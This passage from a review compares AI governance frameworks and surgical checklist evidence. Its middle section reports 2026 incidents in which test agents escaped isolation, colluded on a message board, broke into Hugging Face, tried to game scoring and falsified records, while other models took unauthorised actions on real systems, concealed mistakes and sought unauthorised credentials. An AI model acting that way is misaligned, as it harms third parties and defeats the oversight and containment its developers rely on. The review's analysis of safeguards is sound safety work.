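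The coverage figure also changes very little with what it is supposed to measure. A rural intersection with two AI components and one owner scores 88.1%, almost as much as a city junction with twelve components and three owners. When Butt and his colleagues further merged their twelve controls into eight, none of their structural measures worsened, even though the merger erased distinctions such as the one between assessing a risk and treating it. By the same logic, a single control reading "manage AI risks" could score just as well if someone linked every obligation to it.

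Butt and his colleagues also leave an inconsistency unexplained. They state that all 154 obligations trace to at least one control. If so, a deployment that uses all twelve controls should have 100% coverage, not 91.7%.

They are more persuasive about paperwork. They estimate that separate compliance programmes would need 37 documents and the merged one 20, a cut of 46%, or between 39% and 51% under other assumptions about the separate programmes. Four in five of the merged documents serve all three frameworks. Less paperwork should help companies complete more of what they adopt. But the four transport systems in the evaluation are synthetic, and practitioners have not yet tried the scheme, so nobody knows how much more companies would complete.

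The next table applies the eight test items to Microsoft's crosswalk and to the twelve controls.

| Test item | Nearest NIST requirement, and what the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk matches it to | Nearest control in *UGAF-ITS* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability tests before release | Measure 2.6, safety: verification, monitoring, event logs, risk assessment | Tests against adversarial inputs and cyber threats |
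| 2. Thresholds that trigger action | Map 1.5, risk tolerance: a general clause on planning for risk | Reduce risks "to acceptable levels" |
| 3. Safeguards against loss of control | Map 3.5, human oversight: development processes, documentation, information for users | Human override and safe interruption |
| 4. Protection of model weights | Measure 2.7, security: seven provisions, none headed "security" | Tests against cyber threats |
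| 5. Rules for models used inside the developer | None | None |
| 6. Evaluation by outsiders | Measure 1.3, internal or independent assessors: internal audit, risk and impact assessment | None |
| 7. Reporting of serious incidents | Govern 4.3, incidents and information sharing: external reporting, communication of incidents, and others | Detect, respond to and learn from incidents |
| 8. A duty to stop or withhold a model | Manage 1.1, whether to proceed: responsible use, intended use, development processes, verification | None |

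Most rows have an entry, so a count by topic would give a high score. But a developer could do everything in the right-hand column without testing for dangerous capabilities, guarding its weights against theft by staff, or reporting accidents to a regulator.

### Other control sets

Dhiman sorts the three instruments into eight domains and gives no coverage figure. Seven follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and monitoring. The eighth, "Value-chain, third-party & GPAI governance", combines the Act's duties for general-purpose models with ISO's controls on suppliers.

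Dhiman's eighth domain is the natural place for the insurer with a website chatbot to look, because its model comes from a supplier. It is misleading for a frontier developer, because the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents are the developer's own. Those duties would fit better in the domains on risk assessment, security and monitoring. A developer that uses only models it trained itself could plausibly mark the eighth domain "not applicable".

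His two worked examples do not resolve this, because neither involves the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. Both are high-risk uses of AI by ordinary organisations: a hospital system that decides which scans a radiologist should see first, and a bank's credit-scoring system.

Dhiman acknowledges that this kind of mapping has limits. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish that a system complies with the AI Act, and he calls treating it as proof "a category error with liability consequences". Only harmonised standards, which European bodies are still writing, will create a legal presumption of compliance. Because the three instruments conflict over what counts as risk, he recommends recording all three results side by side, so that a low internal score never overrides a high-risk classification in law. He also concedes that general-purpose and agentic systems are developing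 faster than the instruments, which cover them only in part. A better crosswalk cannot fix that because it can only match existing requirements.

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman published the Unified Control Framework in 2025. It has 42 controls for AI governance, risk management and compliance in companies. Butt and his colleagues note in *UGAF-ITS* that the framework's mapping was tested on Colorado's original AI Act. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to Dhiman, so the test needs repeating. The consultancy Forrester has a similar set with 39 controls.

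The sets have different purposes, but they range from 12 controls to 42 mostly because some authors merged more readily than others. Butt and his colleagues got from 8 to 36 controls out of the same 154 obligations, depending on how strict they made their intent test. At 36, each control drew on only one framework, which defeats the purpose of merging. The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of how much a set has kept from its source frameworks.

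### Counts across many documents

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators have tried to measure coverage on a much larger scale in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects existing lists and classifications of AI risks. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The researchers found about 17,000 articles through searches, citations and expert suggestions, screened about 7,900 of them and kept 43. They added the other 31 documents later on experts' advice.

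The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the documents cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% cover the welfare and rights of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues also found that 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. A developer that relied on a typical list might therefore pay too little attention to models it is still training or using only in-house.

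These results also depend on how broad the categories are. More than 75% of the documents cover the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. But that domain includes poor reliability and lack of transparency as well as dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks, so a document that discussed only lack of transparency would count as covering it.

Rare subjects are the most likely to disappear in a merger. Suppose an editor picks five of these documents at random and keeps every risk that at least two of them mention. If each document has a 7% chance of mentioning multi-agent risks, the chance that the merged list includes them is

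1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4%.

For a subject that 75% of the documents mention, the same calculation gives 98%. An editor who kept every risk that any of the five mentioned would include multi-agent risks about 30% of the time. Merging can therefore widen coverage beyond that of a typical single document, but only if the editor keeps risks that only one source mentions.

Slattery and colleagues didn't assess how likely or severe each risk is, so a count of 8 out of 24 isn't weighted by risk. A short list that covered only weapons and loss of control would score low on their count but could be very valuable to a frontier developer. They also coded the documents without a full second reading and have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

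A list can also include a risk but no measure to address it, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) counts measures instead. It takes 831 measures from 13 documents, including the Unified Control Framework, the Berkeley profile, NIST's generative AI profile and the third draft of the EU Code, and places 98% of them in 23 categories. Testing and auditing was the largest category, with 127 measures, followed by risk management, with 125. Measures to align models with human goals and values were rare.

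The categories are too broad to check a frontier developer's duties. "Testing and auditing" covers red teaming, internal audits, external audits and bug bounties, so it cannot show whether a framework calls for evaluation by outsiders. The team is considering splitting the category by who does the testing and whether it happens before deployment, which would help with two of the eight test items. The team also warns that organisations could take almost any action on AI risk and call it "risk management". In a later paper on the same work, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) still call the classification preliminary.

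Government documents have a similar pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A document scored 1 for each risk it did not mention, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 for a clear description of measures against the risk, usually at least a paragraph long. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort and multi-agent risks were rarely mentioned.

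This separation of breadth from depth is a real improvement on counting links. Hung and colleagues combine the two when they ask how well the documents on a given risk deal with a particular sector:

coverage = √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth.

Share is the proportion of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. Depth is the proportion of those that describe measures in detail. If half the documents on a risk mention healthcare, and one in ten of those goes into detail, the adjusted depth is 0.19 and coverage is √(0.5 × 0.19), or 0.31. If every document that mentions healthcare went into detail, coverage would be 0.71. If none did, it would be 0.22, because documents that only mention the sector still add to the score.

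Hung and colleagues then compare coverage with 272 experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability, converted from a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75, which would leave a gap of 0.44 in the healthcare example. They find that finance and healthcare receive less attention than the experts' ratings suggest they should. They treat the results as a ranking, not as proof that rules are missing. Their sample includes bills that never became law, and it mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being written for it. For example, a bank's use of AI may already fall under banking law.

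Whether a provision is enforced matters as well as how deeply it covers a risk. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 instruments on 29 kinds of risk, reserving the top score of 3 for instruments with both provisions and enforcement mechanisms. The average score is 0.64. On alignment and control, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scores 2.3 and the EU AI Act scores 1.3. On security and conflict, they score 2.3 and 0.5 respectively.

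The Act's scores are probably low because Article 55 is short and the detail is in the Code of Practice. The high scores belong to Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scores zero. A list merged only from company policies would therefore be strong on frontier safety and nearly empty on everything else, roughly the opposite of a list merged from the general frameworks.

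### Mappings made by language models

Language models can compare long texts in minutes, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to rely on them heavily in its study of mitigations. Partway through, it found that AI assistants had missed some measures, merged several into one, and reported others that were not in the documents. It then had people check the extractions against the source documents and review every classification, but it does not give error rates. When a framework is shortened, an invented measure is the easiest of these errors to catch because a reader who looks it up in the source will not find it, whereas a reader has no entry to look up for a missed measure.

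The federal study also depends on a language model. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. Six documents is a small test for a tool used on that many. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which now has over 1,000 documents, most of them American, reports that a systematic validation study is still under way.

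The known errors inflate coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists "governance failure" first among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model handles this category too poorly for that result to be used. Hung and colleagues publish an instruction meant to prevent this mistake, which counts a document that describes governance structures only if it explains how they might fail. They too report high coverage of governance risks, and that finding needs a human check before anyone relies on it.

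Two other studies, both described in *UGAF-ITS*, do report agreement with experts. PASTA, a tool that uses language models to judge AI systems against five policies at once, had a rank correlation of at least 0.626 with expert judgments, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Sovrano and colleagues compared AI-assisted documentation for the AI Act with the views of three legal experts and found statistically significant agreement.

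Neither result shows that a model can safely shorten a framework. A tool that overstated every coverage score by the same amount could still have a perfect rank correlation, because rank correlation measures only the order of the scores. Someone deciding what to cut needs to know how often the tool marks a missing requirement as still present, both overall and for the requirements that matter most. The MIT team used models from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but they would need to be tested in the same way.

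People may also disagree about how to classify an obligation. Butt and his colleagues coded their 154 obligations without an independent check, and plan to have two practitioners code 30 of them separately. They are aiming for a kappa of at least 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study will test their labels for subject, type of obligation and place in the transport system, but not how people would classify the duties for general-purpose models, because none of those duties is among the 154.

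## The record of frontier developers: what they carry out, and what the 2026 incidents tested

Omitting a requirement from a text matters less if frontier developers meet that requirement anyway. Reviewers have scored these companies' published safety policies, and in 2026 several companies disclosed failures that can be checked against the texts.

### Signatures and published frameworks

Most leading Western developers have adopted some form of risk framework. In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

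Around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, developers also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had kept the promise and names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

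Twelve out of eighteen is 67%, close to the 70% assumed for frontier developers in the break-even example. Adoption in this group could therefore rise by at most half. If completion stayed the same, a shorter text with less than two-thirds of the full text's risk-weighted coverage would do less good than the full text does now, even if all eighteen adopted it.

Mistral signed the Code but is among the six developers that had not published their frameworks. The Code allows this because it does not require signatories to publish them in full. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. If Zhipu waited until they did, outsiders would first see the plan when it was already needed.

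### Scores against detailed criteria

Stelling and her colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met fully. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

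Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The table gives the results for the four equally weighted areas. The last column is the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
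| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The imaginary framework is in effect a unified control set that always keeps the strictest wording, and it scores three times the median. A framework that kept only what all twelve share would score at most 8%, because it could not be stronger than Cohere's on any criterion.

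Some of the weakest areas match the eight test items. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. All scored 10% or less on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, which is not among the test items. Governance was also uneven, with seven companies scoring zero on internal audit.

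Counting the topics that policies cover would miss much of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, lists conditions for halting development as a shared element in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge on major steps such as a pause, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

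The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and her colleagues call it aspirational, since other industries have had decades to develop these practices. Franklin rated Anthropic's policy far more generously on alignment and control. Rankings depend on what reviewers count. Google DeepMind and Meta score almost the same here (20% and 21%), but another reviewer, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5% after looking at more than their frameworks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

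The reviewers scored what companies had promised, so none of these figures measures whether companies kept their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a summary of a model's properties and test results), despite a commitment to share such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework, but the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. It is unknown whether the draft would have made xAI act, but removing the thresholds took away outsiders' basis for asking why it had not.

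### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests on isolated virtual computers and left off some of the safeguards used in its released products so that the results would show what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in these tests got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

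Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to carry out. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

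The isolation was the first safeguard to fail. The second was monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI worked out both figures after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards work.

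Staff also had several chances to intervene. OpenAI states in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it could continue. An outage on 4 July revealed that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the new intrusion began the next day. The leaders handling the outage had not understood that agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

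OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly once it knew what had happened. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. By then Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

### Claude models in real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar failures in its own tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth.

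The first three incidents began in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. TechSpot reports that the incidents spanned six runs and that Anthropic called them a "failure of operational security". A random check of 500 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of the six.

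The misconfiguration only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, although it found no attempt to hide what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. Better isolation would not have addressed that failure, because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

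### Did the texts ask for the missing safeguards?

None of the eight test items directly covers isolating a test. The closest is item 3, on loss of control. The EU Code calls for measures to stop a model from copying itself out, which may well involve the same kind of isolation. But a developer could stop a model from copying itself out and still leave agents a route to other people's computers.

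General frameworks at least call for cybersecurity. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI itself recommends familiar practices such as separating systems and giving each user as little access as possible. This supports short frameworks, since a general security requirement that a company carries out properly can do more than a specialised one that it neglects. But a company securing its network usually imagines an attacker on the outside, and a one-line requirement on cybersecurity does not prompt a developer to guard against its own model.

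Anthropic's case fits the general frameworks better. Irregular was a supplier, so the supplier control in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.10.3) covers the arrangement that failed. Outside evaluation (item 6) can itself create a risk, because it adds a second company whose test environment has to be secure.

Of the content that editors removed, the part on unreleased models (item 5) most closely matches the July failure. The EU Code's drafters limited safety reports to models going on the market. OpenAI's research model was never going to be released, so the company might never have had to write a report on it. A report would not have blocked the agents' route to the internet, but OpenAI would have had to consider which safeguards applied to the model, and might have noticed that the monitors did not cover the hacking tests.

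OpenAI's own policies had a similar gap. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached "Critical", the highest capability level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the EU Code and California's law, covers models it has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally.

The warnings that staff missed in May and June were near misses or close to it. The EU Code's drafters dropped the requirement to report near misses separately. Such a requirement might have forced someone at OpenAI to decide how serious the unauthorised internet access in May was. It might also have achieved nothing, since the people who saw the activity did not convey its significance to the leaders who would have had to report it.

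By contrast, the deadlines for reporting serious incidents made little difference in July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after the alert, sooner than the five days the EU Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Public disclosure is different from reporting to a regulator, but delay after detection was not the main problem.

| Safeguard | What happened | General frameworks | Texts for frontier developers |
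|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of tests | Failed at OpenAI and at Anthropic's test partner | General cybersecurity; ISO/IEC 42001 also covers suppliers | EU Code: stop a model copying itself out |
| Rules for unreleased models | OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests | No rule for models still in research | EU Code: lighter tests, with a report only before release. SB 53: describe how internal use is managed |
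| Response to early warnings | OpenAI staff saw signs from May but did not stop the tests for good | Australia: reporting near misses is good practice | EU Code: first draft required reports of near misses, final text does not |
| Reporting of serious incidents | OpenAI went public two days after the alert | Australia: tell regulators "and/or the public" | EU Code: 2 to 15 days. SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

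None of this shows that a fuller text would have prevented the incidents. The two companies had long frameworks and the highest scores in the SaferAI review. OpenAI had listed the undermining of safeguards as a risk, which helped it earn the top score for covering known risks, but its agents still got around its safeguards later.

No frontier developer is known to rely on a ten-point checklist, so there is also no comparison group. Companies that looked for such incidents and published them appear worse than those that did neither. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions a similar disclosure by Meta, but the lack of disclosures from other developers is not evidence that their tests were secure.

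The July break-in is unusually well documented, but OpenAI controlled much of the evidence. It set the dates that METR could investigate and excluded the earlier training incidents and its own planned remedies. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

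The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Such investigations would go well beyond the pre-release testing that the EU Code's provisions on outside evaluation mostly cover.

### What the companies changed

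OpenAI first shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. This requirement covers models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

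The 30-minute rule connects a test, a threshold and a duty to stop. Australia's revision removed that connection. The rule is also far more specific than anything in the general frameworks. But specific rules cost money to follow. eWeek reports that the monitoring increases the computing needed for development by about 20%, an expense that a developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to avoid.

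In September OpenAI introduced its own rules for disclosing misconduct by its models. As Fried and Sabin report, it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It also disclosed six more incidents, in which models had, for example, concealed mistakes or looked for login details they were not authorised to use. The earliest dated from the previous October. OpenAI said it was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. These cases seem to have caused no serious harm, so the new rules partly restore the near-miss reporting that the EU Code dropped. But complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, and a break-in like the one in July would probably be one of them.

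OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

The new containment did not hold at first. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments it then built and how it used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, rules out live internet connections during frontier training. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet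 anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The second pause is better evidence that the duty to stop works in practice than any sentence in a framework.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. These terms are broader than METR's terms at OpenAI, and they come closer to the outside scrutiny in item 6 than an ordinary pre-release test does.

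All of these changes are voluntary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the incidents show the industry needs stronger standards, and urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Until governments do, OpenAI can revise the 30-minute rule or the ban on internet access as easily as it introduced them. California could enforce those rules under SB 53 only if OpenAI wrote them into its published framework, and a blog post may not count as part of that framework.

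## Trials and before-and-after studies of checklists in medicine and research

Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some AI developers used a long framework and others a short one. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have introduced short checklists in hospitals and counted deaths and complications before and after. Other researchers have tested a checklist that scientists fill in when they publish animal experiments.

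People who favour short lists usually claim that more organisations adopt them, that adopters complete more of them, and that they do more good. The first two claims are about what people do, and the third is about results. Medical researchers similarly distinguish adherence, the share of recommended steps that staff carry out, from outcome, which is what happens to the patient. In a very large trial in India, adherence rose steeply but the outcome did not change.

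### The WHO's surgical checklist

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe how they condensed the 2008 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on safe surgery into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks of the patient's identity, allergies or antibiotics. For others, team members introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

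The researchers introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff carried out all six measured steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after.

The figures for individual hospitals don't fit well with the explanation that patients did better because staff followed more of the steps.

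| Hospital | Patients for whom staff did all six steps, before and after | Patients with a complication, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6%, 55.3% | 7.8%, 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8%, 51.0% | 13.5%, 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1%, 63.7% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4%, 18.1% | 10.1%, 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7%, 92.1% | 12.4%, 8.0% |
| 8 | 0%, 51.7% | 6.1%, 3.6% |

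Complications fell by two-fifths at hospital 1, where staff were already doing nearly everything on the checklist, but by only a fifth at hospital 2, where adherence rose greatly. Hospital 5 scored zero for adherence throughout because its staff almost never documented an airway check. But the share of its patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so that single item may account for most of the improvement.

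The study had no control hospitals, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues could not rule out this effect, though they found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

They also compared having a list with not having one, so they did not test whether a short list works better than a long one. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the project, said at the time that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world" (Harvard School of Public Health). His team carefully tested a list it had designed to be short, but never varied the length.

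### Near-universal use in Ontario

Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme to introduce the list within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide came to use it or express an interest in it, according to *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014).

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* traces the policy to an earlier success in Michigan, where catheter infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. Ontario's hospitals soon reported using checklists in at least 98% of operations.

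Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 procedures in total. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more.

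The confidence interval for this result runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a reduction as large as the one in the pilot, but not a smaller one. If the observed difference was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the time it takes to read out a list. The fall in deaths at the pilot's four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was also not significant.

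Defenders of the checklist mostly doubt that Ontario's surgeons were really using it. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape questioned the hospitals' own compliance figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Clinicians writing for Longwoods, including one who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, objected to the study's methods and worried that publishing it would harm patients.

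If Leape is right, nearly every hospital adopted a list but many teams did not complete it, and the ministry could not detect this because it collected only what hospitals reported. Regulators who ask companies whether they "use" an AI framework would have the same problem. The Ontario results also provide little evidence about whether short lists attract voluntary users, since the hospitals were under government pressure.

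### Full and partial completion

Other researchers have looked at whether patients do better when staff complete the whole list. In a study of five British hospitals, described in AHRQ PSNet's *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, staff completed the whole list in 62% of cases. Those patients' odds of a complication were more than 40% lower, although low-risk patients did not seem to benefit. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole list in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the list was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower when staff completed all of it, no lower when they completed part of it, and 57% higher when they completed none of it.

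The last figure is a reason to distrust the others, because introducing a list and then ignoring it should leave patients about as safe as before. A more likely explanation is that staff skip the list in emergencies, when patients are at higher risk of dying anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this selection explains much of the apparent harm, and it would also exaggerate the benefit of full completion. Comparing AI companies that complete a framework with those that don't would have the same flaw, because careful companies are more likely to complete one.

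### A list about five times as long

Dutch researchers led by de Vries tested a much longer checklist, the Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS), which has nearly 100 items (MJA InSight+, 2010) and covers the patient's whole stay from admission to discharge. The study compared more than 7,500 patients treated before and after six hospitals introduced the list (Jenkins, 2011, *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes*). Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. In a sample of the forms, the median form had 80% of its items filled in.

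The SURPASS study is in some ways better evidence than the WHO pilot. Outcomes at five similar hospitals without the list did not change over the same period, and SURPASS was presented to staff as a way to improve care, not as research. The hospitals that used it already had high standards. Deaths fell by the same amount with SURPASS as with the WHO list, though SURPASS is about five times as long, which counts against the view that only short lists work.

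SURPASS gives the hospital broad coverage, but each person who uses it has only a handful of items to complete. Patient Safety Solutions' *SURPASS* (2010) describes it as a series of eleven much shorter checklists. The ward doctor, surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each complete their own, and each list mainly covers things that someone relying on memory could easily miss.

The length did make SURPASS harder to adopt. Introducing it took nine months, compared with between a week and a month for the hospitals in the WHO pilot. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten years later only one study, a smaller one from India, had repeated the test of SURPASS. That study, *Effect of Comprehensive Surgical Safety System on Patients’ Outcome*, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

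Storesund and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a checklist's length. Three departments of a Norwegian hospital already used the WHO list, and the researchers added the parts of SURPASS that cover the periods before and after the operation. They introduced these lists one department at a time, without randomising the order, and compared 3,892 procedures before the change with 5,117 after it.

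Staff completed the added lists much less often than the WHO list. They filled in all three parts of the WHO list for 66% of procedures, but all five added lists for before surgery for only 6%. That comparison is a little unfair, because five different people each had to complete a list. When each list is counted separately, staff completed 87% of the WHO parts, 56% of the added lists for before surgery and 32% of those for afterwards. Staff also had years of practice with the WHO list, which was mandatory.

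The extra lists may have slightly reduced use of the WHO list, which staff completed in full for 73% of procedures before the change. But the share of neurosurgery patients also more than doubled in the later period, so the new lists may not have caused the drop.

The longer version still seems to have helped patients. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the odds of a complication were 27% lower with the added lists. Deaths did not change. The raw complication rate rose from 14.7% to 16.5%, so the finding depends heavily on the adjustment. The confidence interval (a reduction of between 2% and 46%) also only just excludes no effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that a longer list can do more good even when it is completed less.

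### Better adherence without better outcomes in childbirth

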